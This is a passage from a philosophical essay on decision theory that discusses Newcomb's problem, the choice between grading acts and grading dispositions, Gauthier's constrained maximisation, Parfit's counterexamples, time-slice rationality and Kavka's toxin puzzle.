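Rachel had some control over her character before Friday, and she has control over her act on Monday. This difference in timing favours grading the act only if we are asking what she controls *when she chooses*. We often criticise people for things they can't control at the time. A man who is always late deserves criticism for being like that, even though he couldn't have become punctual by this morning. Joyce can agree, since his Rachel admits that hers was the worse type to be. The argument from control therefore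 shows, at most, that a bad grade for Rachel's disposition isn't a bad grade for what she did on Monday. It doesn't show that dispositions can't be rational or irrational.

Some one-boxers reply, more radically, that causing something isn't the only way to control it. Suppose the twins in the prisoner's dilemma are a computer program and an exact copy of it, running deterministically on identical inputs and too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. They will do the same thing, so the program's only possible results are $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. But a program that followed CDT would defect. If it started out 1% confident that its copy would cooperate, it would value cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000, although it could be certain that cooperating would bring it $1,000,000.

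Defenders of this wider kind of control appeal to free will. The program's state when the copy was made, together with the rules it runs on, already settled what both would do. Many philosophers think that people can choose freely even in a world where the past settles everything. If they are right, the program is free to cooperate or defect, though only one of these fits its past. Its choice doesn't alter the past. But in such a world nobody makes the future different from what it was always going to be either, and we still say that people control what happens next. Defenders therefore ask why control should run only forwards.

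An act-grader can answer that the program's choice helps to cause what happens next but not the program's earlier state. This works in most cases, but I doubt that it is enough for exact copies, where defecting means preferring $1,000 to a million. Those who accept a wider kind of control have to say where it ends. Buying a first-class ticket is evidence of wealth, but nobody thinks that travellers control their bank balances by buying one. The case of a fallible psychologist falls somewhere between exact copies and the ticket. FDT extends control to whatever computes the same function.

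Someone who accepts this wider control can still grade acts. The program's act of cooperating gets the better grade because of what it secures in the wider sense, and we don't have to mention any policy or disposition. So one can reject CDT's advice to the twins and still think we should grade what the agent does now.

### Wealth held and wealth created

One-boxers also ask what could show that a way of choosing is rational, if not its results. Lewis at first hoped for a reply that both sides could accept, that a predictor might reward irrationality, whatever rationality turned out to be. He decided that one-boxers needn't agree. Suppose a predictor announced that he would leave the million only for people who make the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. If that choice were one-boxing, his announcement would make one-boxing strong evidence of a million, and so rational by EDT's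 standard after all. The same goes for two-boxing. If the two choices were tied, he would never leave the million, so taking both would be better by $1,000 and they wouldn't be tied. No such predictor is possible, so a follower of EDT can consistently believe that rational people never expect to end up poorer than irrational ones. Lewis called the result a standoff.

Wells thinks riches do show who chose well when everyone has had the same opportunities, and he devises a case of this kind that counts against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or an invoice for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and he expects you to take it for free, and leaves it off if the box holds the invoice and he expects you to pay.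 Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide whether the light is on. You can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Assume for simplicity that he is never wrong. If the light is on, a follower of EDT reasons that paying for the box guarantees the cheque and gains her $3,000. Taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. So she would pay for the box whatever she saw, and lose $2,000 on average. She foresees this, pays $2,000 not to look, and then takes the box for free, losing only $1,000 on average overall. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The coin has the same odds for both of them, so it can't explain the gap.

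This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't support grading acts rather than policies, because "Take the box for free, whatever the light shows" is also the policy with the best average result.

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a connection between rationality and riches that a two-boxer can accept in every decision problem. The paper is a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so over many rounds Erica averages $900,000 and Chloe $101,000. Chloe's first idea is that a choice is irrational if the alternative would have earned more in the situations that people who make that choice tend to face. This favours two-boxing, but it fails in a game with two doors. The predictor puts $100 behind the door he expects you not to choose, and he is right 80% of the time. Whichever door you choose, the other would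 have earned more on average, so both choices would be irrational.

Chloe ends up comparing how much each choice squanders. Write A for a choice, B for the alternative, and S₁, S₂ and so on for the states that the agent can't affect:

amount squandered by A = P(S₁ | A) × [U(B & S₁) − U(A & S₁)] + P(S₂ | A) × [U(B & S₂) − U(A & S₂)] + …

A choice is irrational if the alternative wastes less. In a third game, envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise.

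| Choice | Average winnings | What the alternative would have won in the same situations | Squandered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $900,000 | $901,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | −$1,000 |
| Either door | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Both doors are now permissible, because neither wastes more than the other. Two-boxing is rational because it gains $1,000 that one-boxing gives up. Chloe compares one-boxers to an heir who inherits a fortune and invests it badly. His wealth is little evidence of good judgement. To assess his judgement, we need to know what his choices added.

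The envelopes are an awkward case for Chloe, who has to take X even though it earns half as much on average as Y. She accepts that people can end up poor because they are rational. Erica thinks this is silly. She believes she deserves credit for her full boxes, since leaving the thousand behind is such good evidence that the million is there. Chloe gives her none, because Chloe's measure holds the contents of the boxes fixed when comparing the two choices. Gallow has therefore answered the charge that two-boxers don't care about results, but the answer works only for people who already think that a choice should get credit for what it causes and nothing more.

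### An argument from guidance

Most two-boxers rely on a dominance principle, which forbids choosing an option that does worse than another in every state the agent can't affect. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, support two-boxing but reject this principle. In their counterexample, an agent can press a white or a black button with either hand. A predictor has put $100 on the button he expects her not to press and nothing on the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones.

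Pressing white with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing white with the left, wherever the $100 is, and the same is true of black. But people who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, and people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand. They deny that a one-boxer can appeal to averages in the same way, because both groups choose in a room that contains exactly $105, whereas one-boxers nearly always choose in a room with over a million dollars and two-boxers in a room with $1,000.

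Spencer and Wells replace dominance with a different principle. Objectively, you ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best, but the rational "ought" has to be able to guide you. Suppose you know that the middle one of three closed boxes contains $9, and that one of the others contains $10 and the other nothing. Objectively, you ought to take the box with $10, but you don't know which it is, so rationally you ought to take the middle one. Sometimes, though, you can know which option would turn out best, and would still know it after learning that you were going to choose that option. They argue that you must then choose it.

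In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes would leave her with more than taking one, and learning that she will take both doesn't change this. So she should take both. With the buttons, she can't have such stable knowledge, because as soon as she expects to press white with her right hand, she has reason to think the money is on black.

A one-boxer has to deny that she objectively ought to do whatever would turn out best. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, suggested to Spencer and Wells that she objectively ought to do whatever she would expect to be best if she knew every fact that her choice gives her no evidence about. Spencer and Wells reply with a case in which another predictor distributes $100 between boxes A and B to frustrate her, and an envelope holds $40. If all $100 happens to be in A, they think it obvious that she objectively ought to take A, but by Ahmed's standard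 she ought to take the envelope.

I find this the most persuasive argument for two-boxing because it doesn't start from a formula for expected utility. But it does start from acts, since Spencer and Wells take the options to be decisions the agent can make now and ask what would result from each. Someone who grades policies can agree that taking both boxes has the better result, but deny that the first question to ask about a rational agent is which decision has the better result.

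### One-boxers who know themselves

In *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, Pruss (2025) argues that one-boxing principles undermine themselves. If you know you have the character of a one-boxer, you can infer that the predictor expected you to one-box, and so that there is money in both boxes. Pruss thinks you should then obviously take both, even if you expect to be too weak-willed to do it. A two-boxer who knows her own character infers that box B is empty, and should also take both. So only two-boxers can learn their own character and keep following their principles.

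Two-boxers have the opposite problem, since a two-boxer who expects to meet the predictor has reason to wish for different principles. Pruss doesn't find this troubling, because it could happen with any principle, even a correct one, if a madman tortured everyone who accepted it. In his earlier post, Pruss imagined a dictator who kills everyone who isn't disposed to two-box.

The strength of his argument depends on what the predictor detects. If the predictor goes by character alone, a one-boxer who knows her character gets no further evidence about the million from her act, so EDT recommends that she take both boxes, just as it does when she can see the million. But if the predictor also foresees lapses, finding herself about to take both boxes would give her reason to doubt that the million is there. She could then have EDT's reason to leave the $1,000 even if she knew her own character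 perfectly.

Pruss's argument also won't persuade someone who thinks that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Pruss mentions that some people think this. They would tell a self-aware one-boxer that knowing the box is full doesn't change what she should do, because they grade her policy for full boxes, and that policy is why this one is full.

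## Is an act rational if it comes from a rational disposition?

Joyce's Rachel believes that it was better to be the refusing type, and also that people of either type should take the bill. David Gauthier thought that dispositions and acts can't be judged separately in this way. He held that an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that is best to have, even when another act would have had a better outcome.

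In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that it can be rational to be moral. He understands morality as an impartial limit on the pursuit of one's own interests. Economists identify rationality with that pursuit, so the two seem to conflict. But when each person pursues her own utility directly, the result is often worse for everyone than another they could have reached. Two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, for example, would do better to agree to cooperate. Gauthier has to explain why a rational person would keep such an agreement if she could gain by breaking it.

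### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever has the highest expected utility for her, so she defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate with her and defects against everyone else. Her constraint lowers her utility only when she meets another constrained maximiser, because she could then do even better by defecting.

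Which disposition benefits a person more depends on how well people can judge each other's dispositions. Gauthier assumes that people are *translucent*, which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes get them wrong.

Suppose each person gets 1 if she defects while the other cooperates, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if both defect, and 0 if she cooperates while the other defects, where 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will misjudge her but be recognised herself, and so be exploited. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

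Two people who don't cooperate get u′ each, so we can start from there. With probability r, a constrained maximiser meets another one, and with probability p they then cooperate, which adds u″ − u′. With probability 1 − r she meets a straightforward maximiser, who exploits her with probability q, and she loses u′. So:

EU(constrained) = u′ + r × p × (u″ − u′) − (1 − r) × q × u′

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting constrained ones:

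EU(straightforward) = u′ + r × q × (1 − u′)

Constrained maximising pays if its expected utility is higher. Rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/(r(u″ − u′))

The fraction (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) is what a person gains by exploiting someone divided by what she gains by cooperating. The rest of the right-hand side reflects the harm that exploiters do to constrained maximisers, and it shrinks as constrained maximisers become more common.

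Suppose u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers. The right-hand side is then 2 + 1 = 3, so p must be more than three times q. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time, the results are:

| Chance of exploitation (q) | Constrained maximiser | Straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.383 | 0.433 |

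If only a tenth of the population were constrained maximisers, p would have to be more than eleven times q for constrained maximising to yield more expected utility than straightforward maximising. If p and q are equal, it never does, because (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) is always greater than 1.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that a constrained maximiser could be exploited by accident if she cooperates with another who has failed to recognise her. He also objects that the argument may apply only to one person entering a population who follow simple rules and don't choose rationally. This matters because the formula treats r as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. With the payoffs above, if p is four times q, constrained maximising is the better choice only if more than a third of the population already do it. Below that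 level, each newcomer does better as a straightforward maximiser, and constrained maximisers remain a minority.

### From the disposition to the act

An act-grader can accept the formula, since it only compares dispositions. Gauthier further claims that two constrained maximisers who cooperate both act rationally, even though each gets 2/3 and could have got 1 by defecting. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier means that constrained maximisation is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just that believing it is advantageous.

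The principle also applies to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's forecast plays the role of recognition. According to MacIntosh's *Preference's Progress* (1991), Gauthier explicitly defended acting on rational dispositions in his 1989 paper "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor". The principle favours one-boxing for Nora, because that act expresses the disposition with far higher average winnings. For the same reason, it favours leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent version if she sees that B is full.

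### The two harvests

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) changed his account so that it relied on the commitments a person makes. His main example, adapted from Hume, is about two farmers, here called Ada and Ben. Ada's crops will be ready next week and Ben's a week later. Both would do better harvesting the two farms together than working alone, and Ben will help Ada if he expects her to help him in return. But Ada is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida. She has no particular feelings for Ben, and once he has helped her, helping him would only make her worse off. If she judges each act by how her life would go from then on, she will refuse. Ben knows this, so he doesn't help her, and both harvest alone.

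Ada would gain by assuring Ben that she'll return his help. Suppose she is a poor liar and he is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance would work. She can't sincerely assure him that she'll do something if she believes she is rational and knows she'll have sufficient reason not to do it.

Someone might answer that Ada does as well as a rational person in her position can, much as Lewis said that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. Gauthier replies that rationality doesn't limit what someone can do the way weakness or a lack of talent for lying does. An act is possible for a rational person if she would do it, or at least might, given sufficient reason. So Ada can help Ben, and the remaining question is whether she has sufficient reason to.

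Gauthier argues that Ada acts rationally if she returns Ben's help, because she should choose among whole courses of action. It would be best for her to give Ben a sincere assurance, accept his help and then not return it. She could do all of these things, but she couldn't choose them together, because to give a sincere assurance she has to intend to keep it. The best course she can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Helping Ben is part of that course, so it is rational, even though refusing would be better for her by then.

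More exactly, Gauthier limits Ada to acts that she could have intended while doing what she has already done. Refusing to help Ben isn't one of them, because she couldn't have intended to refuse while sincerely assuring him that she would help. This restriction applies only if she expects to be better off keeping her commitment than if she had never made it. Gauthier accepts that, by the same reasoning, someone who earned a million dollars by intending to drink an unpleasant toxin should then drink it.

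Gauthier also answers an objector who thinks that Ada should convince herself that helping Ben is rational, although it isn't. He thinks this objector treats acts too much like beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how anyone reasoned, so a useful belief can still be false. The objector assumes that acts also have an independent standard, which is whether they make the agent's life go best from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this. For him, a way of deliberating is rational if using it does most to make one's life go well, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as Ada's assurance, and an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

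This version treats Newcomb's problem a little differently. If Nora commits herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, she should keep to it, because she expects to be far richer than if she had made no commitment. But suppose the boxes are transparent, and she committed herself to taking only B whatever she saw, and she sees that B is empty. She should then take both boxes, because keeping her commitment would leave her with nothing, and without it she could have had $1,000. An agent who hears about the problem only after the forecast has made no commitment, so Gauthier's rule about commitments gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. His general test for ways of deliberating might give her one, if the predictor can detect how she deliberates.

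### Threats

Gauthier treated assurances and threats differently because Ada has to help Ben only after her assurance has worked, whereas she has to carry out a threat only after it has failed.

Suppose Ben's farm lies beyond Ada's on a lane to the public road, and they have always maintained the shared part of the lane together. Ben decides to stop, since Ada needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair. If he still stops, carrying out the threat would be worse for her than maintaining the lane alone, as she would have done if she had never threatened him. So carrying out the threat wouldn't be rational, and if she foresees this, she can't sincerely make it.

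In earlier work on nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued that if it was rational to make a threat, it is rational to carry it out, provided that the agent still thinks she judged the odds correctly. He changed his mind because when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it wasn't her best course of action, though she had believed it was. Ada learns nothing like this when Ben helps her, since his help is what she hoped for.

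The new test also rules out some assurances. In Gauthier's example, Ada gets 5 and Ben gets 9 if he doesn't help her. If he helps and she returns the help, he gets 10, and she has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. If he helps and she doesn't return it, he gets 0 and she gets 10. Giving and keeping an assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to her, more than 5. But if she is unlucky, keeping it would leave her with 0, and the test doesn't require her to. So the only assurance she can sincerely give is that she will return his help if she is lucky. This is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to Ben, less than 9, so he turns her down.

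Gauthier's solution is to let people commit to policies. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating may be a mistake in a particular case, but the firm can still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In the same way, someone with a policy of making and enforcing threats should carry out a failed threat if the policy as a whole has left her better off than having none.

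This doesn't extend to *apocalyptic threats*, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. Suppose someone can make a threat that has a 99% chance of working. She would gain 100 if it worked and lose 1,000 if it failed and she carried it out. Making it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so it looks worthwhile. But if it failed, she would lose more by carrying it out than her policy had ever gained her, so she wouldn't do it and therefore can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admits that this can prevent a rational person from making a threat that would have saved her. He thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will seem best from every point in a person's life.

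MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, thinks that the earlier account was better by Gauthier's own standard, which is that the correct theory is the one that makes our lives go best if we follow it. The new account protects people from the unlikely event of having to carry out a disastrous threat, but exposes them to enemies whom they could probably have deterred. MacIntosh suggests that people following the new account choose their intentions to avoid the worst possible outcome, whereas under the earlier account they chose them to maximise expected utility. In the example above, the agent gives up an expected gain of 89 to avoid a 1% chance of having to ruin herself.

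### A bomb and a coconut

Derek Parfit thought Gauthier's principle seems plausible mainly because we apply it to promises, which many of us think we should keep anyway. He therefore tested it on threats in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

A man and a woman who can read each other's characters are stranded on a desert island. The man has a bomb and has become someone who carries out his threats, hoping to make the woman his slave. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Is it rational for her to refuse? Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's principle. The table shows what each implies in this case, in a variation where her disposition once saved her life, and in the case of the two farmers.

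| Version | Acting on a disposition is rational if… | Refuse the coconut, if the disposition once saved her life? | Return Ben's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | the agent acquired it because she reasonably believed this would make her life go better | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better | Yes | Yes |
| (C) | she has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now | No | No |

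Gauthier needs a principle that allows her to hand over the coconut and also requires Ada to help Ben. None of the three principles does both.

Gauthier originally held (A) and accepted that the woman should refuse and die. He pointed out that she may have had good reason to think that her disposition to ignore threats would be less useful with any exception, even one for disastrous threats. A bomber who knew about that exception would make disastrous threats.

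He later moved to (B). If the disposition has never done her any good and is about to kill her, she no longer has reason to believe that it made her life go better, so (B) doesn't imply that she should act on it. Parfit therefore changes the story. He supposes that she would have died some time ago without the disposition, perhaps by obeying a fatal order, and that a rescue party has just landed, so she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition has still made her life go better on the whole, so (B) implies that she should refuse and be killed. Gauthier's 1994 test for policies seems to have the same result, because her policy of ignoring threats has given her extra years of life, and dying now is better than having died earlier.

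Version (C) avoids this, but it no longer supports keeping agreements. Ada's trustworthiness benefits her while Ben is deciding whether to help. Once her crops are in, she would do better to stop being trustworthy for long enough to break her word, unless she is negotiating another agreement at the time.

Gauthier could claim that Ada is unable to lose her disposition, and that it can't be rational for her to do something she is unable to do. Parfit answers that we are able to act differently, in the relevant sense, if only our own desires and dispositions prevent us from doing so. Gauthier would find this hard to reject, since he similarly argues that Ada's rationality doesn't make it impossible for her to help Ben.

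MacIntosh calls for an explanation of why Ada should keep her disposition. Before Ben decides whether to help, she does best to be disposed to cooperate, but after he has helped, she does best to be disposed to defect. If it is rational to act on the disposition that is best to have, she should then defect. Ben can foresee this, so he won't help. Gauthier replied in correspondence that a person whose commitments lapsed in this way wouldn't have the best way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that Gauthier has described a way of deliberating in which commitments don't lapse. Gauthier's rule that Ada may do only what she could have intended when she made the commitment would require her to keep her word. But Gauthier judges the rule by how well it gets Ada what she wants. Her wants haven't changed, and after Ben has helped,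 she would get more of what she wants by dropping the rule.

### The robber and the drug

Another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Case, challenges even (C). A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Even if the man gives in, the robber may kill them all to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber can see that threats are now useless and that the man can't call the police, so he is more likely to leave without killing anyone. But until the robber leaves, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

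Everyone agrees that it was rational to take the drug. According to Gauthier's principle, the beatings and the burning are rational too, since they come from a disposition that is in the man's interests at the time. Gauthier accepts this and replies that these acts are good for the man, because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows how it works, so the acts have no good effects. Under Gauthier's principle they are still rational, provided they do less harm than the insanity does good. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. He concludes that it can be rational to cause oneself to have a disposition and irrational to act on it.

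In his debate with Lewis about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier argued for linking the rationality of an act to the rationality of the disposition behind it. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do it. Gauthier replied that if we accept a policy, we can't consistently reject the acts it requires. But according to Parfit, the policy requires only the disposition, and the acts are unwelcome side effects of it. For example, the man needs to be insane, but he doesn't need to burn his manuscripts.

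This fits the man with the drug better than it fits Ada. When she helps Ben, she does what she committed herself to doing, whereas the man never committed himself to burning anything. So Gauthier has a better answer on his 1994 account than on his 1986 one. He can say that the man's acts don't carry out any commitment, and that no rational way of deliberating supports them. For this to work, he would have to explain why being insane for an hour doesn't count as a way of deliberating, since it makes the man's life go better.

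### Can a false theory support a true one?

Parfit also examines Gauthier's reasons for accepting the principle. He calls the standard self-interest theory S and Gauthier's theory G. Under S, an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the agent, while under G, an act is rational if it comes from a disposition with the best expected results. Gauthier originally started from S. He argued that it would be better for us to believe G, so under S, it is rational to believe G, and he concluded that G is true.

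Shelly Kagan objected that if S is true, G must be false, because the two are incompatible. If S is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to S. Either way, the argument doesn't support G.

Gauthier later argued for G without assuming S. Parfit thinks the argument still depends on the idea that a belief about which acts are rational is true if holding it is in our interests. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that the only rational acts are those done by someone named Bertie who is wearing a pink bow tie. This belief would be useful but false. Gauthier had agreed that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

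The forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* uses Parfit's arguments against judging a decision theory by how well its followers do. In its example, a demon tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational, much as Pruss's madman tortures everyone who accepts a certain principle.

In 1994, Gauthier no longer relied on the claim that believing his theory is useful. He argued that the reasons we get from an aim shouldn't defeat that aim, so we should prefer an account of rational deliberation that doesn't defeat itself to one that does. Parfit answers that S doesn't misdirect us, since it implies that we should acquire the best dispositions if we can, and only that some of the resulting acts are irrational. He also points out that, on Gauthier's own theory, reasoning well about what to *believe* could make us worse off if someone rewarded bad reasoning. Gauthier thought no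 theory could avoid this. Parfit replies that a theory could easily avoid it by counting any reasoning as rational if it is in our interests, but that this wouldn't make the theory any better.

Gauthier can respond to this reply by contrasting beliefs with acts. He can say that beliefs should be true, so we shouldn't redefine good reasoning about them, but that no comparable standard applies to particular acts. His theory depends on the claim about acts. If each act has its own standard, an advantageous disposition can produce irrational acts, as Parfit says. Gauthier's argument shows that we can do without such a standard, but it doesn't show that we must.

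### Changing what one wants

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) agrees with Gauthier that cooperating can be rational, and with those who evaluate acts directly that an act is rational only if it best satisfies the agent's preferences at the time. MacIntosh combines these views by asking what a disposition to cooperate consists of. If it is a psychological mechanism, such as a compulsion produced by hypnosis, it makes people cooperate against their preferences, and their cooperation is neither rational nor voluntary. If it is a preference for cooperating, their cooperation is rational and voluntary, but the disposition no longer constrains them, since they are doing what they most want to do.

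MacIntosh prefers the second interpretation. He thinks that people in a prisoner's dilemma should first change their preferences so that they want, above all, to cooperate with others who have the same preference. With the payoffs used earlier, a constrained maximiser gets 2/3 by cooperating with another and 1 by defecting. If she comes to value cooperating with such people for its own sake by more than 1/3, she will prefer to cooperate. She had good reason to change, because others will now cooperate with her. Once she has changed, she no longer has the reason to defect that she had on Gauthier's theory. Her new preference doesn't expose her to exploitation, because it doesn't extend to people who lack it.

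MacIntosh later applied this idea to threats. A leader who hates harm might be able to deter a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. MacIntosh thinks she should make herself want to retaliate. She could then rationally intend to do it and, if deterrence failed, rationally do it. He argues that theories that forbid such intentions contradict themselves, because they also require her to do what will serve her desires, which includes acquiring the intention, perhaps even by having herself brainwashed.

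He expects many philosophers to regard adopting a new aim for the sake of the old one as a kind of bad faith. A more basic difficulty is that the leader who retaliates is doing what she originally most wanted to avoid. Her act is rational by the preferences she has now, but this will not satisfy anyone who thinks her original preferences were the ones that mattered.

Someone who thinks decision theory evaluates acts can accept much of MacIntosh's view, because decision theory takes an agent's goals as given. If Nora could make herself prefer leaving the $1,000 behind to taking it, taking only box B would be rational under CDT. But she might not be able to change what she wants, just as most people can't change their dispositions by choosing to. If she still cares only about money when she faces the boxes, she has no reason to one-box on MacIntosh's view.

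## Does rationality judge an agent over time or only at a moment?

On Gauthier's account, the assurance that Ada gave Ben last week can settle what is rational for her this week, even though keeping it no longer gets her anything she wants. Some philosophers deny that a commitment can do this, because they think the standards of rationality apply to how a person is at a particular moment. On their view, Ada's past self has no more authority over her than a stranger does.

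### Time-slice rationality

A *time-slice* is a person at one moment. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends two theses about time-slices. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes you ought to have at a time, such as your beliefs, don't depend directly on your attitudes at other times. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should influence you in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss defends a similar position, which she calls time-slice epistemology. Hedden's paper is about belief, and his 2015 book *Reasons without Persons* also applies the view to choice.

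The past can still matter indirectly. Ada remembers what she told Ben, and if she cares about keeping her word, she has a reason to help him now. Synchronicity rules out only a requirement that comes from the past assurance itself.

Hedden raises an obvious objection to the theses with the example of a physicist called Fickle Frank. Frank adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, at mid-morning, at lunch and at tea, without learning anything in between. He seems irrational, but a conference hall full of physicists who disagree about the same question does not. This suggests that we have to be consistent with our earlier selves but not with other people. Hedden answers that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. Frank has the same evidence all day, and Hedden thinks that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of opinions. So most of Frank's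 opinions go against his evidence at the moment he holds them.

Hedden's main argument uses a puzzle about personal identity. A machine in New York scans a woman called Pre, vaporises her body, and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is Pre. Suppose Lefty, the one in Los Angeles, learns something as soon as she appears. We can work out what she should believe from her evidence, without deciding whether she is Pre. But the standard rule for revising beliefs, *conditionalization*, requires a person's new probabilities to equal her own old probabilities, conditional on what she has learned. So the rule ties Lefty to Pre's old probabilities only if Lefty is Pre. Hedden concludes that no requirement of rationality should refer to personal identity over time.

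He also argues from the idea that to be rational is to think and act sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental states. In an example he takes from Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains as she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains. She can be certain of this on the way, but once she arrives, she should be only 50% confident, because she would have the same memories if she had come by sea. Under conditionalization, she would stay certain, since she has learned nothing new.

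Impartiality implies that you should treat your past and future selves much like advisers. If a weather forecaster knows more than you do, you should adopt her opinion about rain, and you should adopt your future self's opinion for the same reason if you expect to know more by then. But if you expect to get drunk tonight and think you're fit to drive, you shouldn't believe now that you will be. So if Nora resolved last night to leave the $1,000 behind, she should treat that resolution this morning much as she would a friend's advice, and follow it if she knew something last night that she has since forgotten.

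### Resolute choice and plans

Edward McClennen defended almost the opposite view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Suppose Ulysses knows that he'll want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them. If he is what theorists call a sophisticated chooser, he plans around this fact and has his crew tie him to the mast. A *resolute* chooser decides that the best plan is to sail past without ropes, and he keeps to it when the singing starts because he settled on it. McClennen argues on practical grounds that resolute people do better by their own standards, since they can carry out plans that someone who reconsiders at every step could complete only by paying for ropes, if at all.

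Bratman's planning theory gives plans a more modest authority. People usually make partial plans, such as flying home on Sunday, and fill in the details later. They then have to work out things like how to get to the airport, and the plan rules out anything that would clash with it. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman holds that planners are subject to norms of consistency, of choosing means to their ends, and of stability over time. He thinks the usefulness of being a planner doesn't fully explain why someone should obey these norms in a particular case. He adds that the norms track what it takes for a planner to govern herself, at a time and over time, and this leads him to a "modest plan conservatism".

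A time-slice theorist can explain much of this stability without giving past plans any authority. Reconsidering takes effort, other people have made arrangements around the plan, and the plan may reflect careful thought that the person can't now repeat. These are all reasons the person has now. To see what is still in dispute, we need a case in which no present reason favours keeping the plan.

### The toxin puzzle

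*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a billionaire who offers Nora a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get paid, and she is free to change her mind once the money is in her account.

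Suppose she would give $10,000 to avoid the illness. Then her results are:

| | She has the intention at midnight | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks the toxin | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| She doesn't drink it | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Drinking costs her $10,000 in either column, just as one-boxing costs $1,000 whatever is in box B. EDT won't recommend drinking either, because by the afternoon Nora will have seen her bank balance, and her choice won't be evidence about it. She can foresee all of this tonight, and if she plans to change her mind in the morning, she doesn't intend to drink. The contract forbids her from forcing herself to drink by promising someone or by hiring a hitman to kill her if she backs out. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

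Kavka concludes that she has every reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He thinks an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, not a command she could simply give herself at midnight. We can't intend whatever we like, any more than we can believe whatever we like.

The time-slice view gives a similar answer about the drinking. By the afternoon, Nora has nothing to gain from the toxin, and her earlier intention gives her no further reason to drink it. What she can decide at midnight depends on what she believes about herself. If options are decisions, and people can't make decisions that they expect to be ineffective, then Nora can't decide to drink while knowing she will reconsider. But if she wrongly believed that she always carries out her decisions, she could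 decide to drink, and this would be her best option. The next afternoon, with the million in her account, she could reconsider and pour the toxin away, and neither decision would be irrational.

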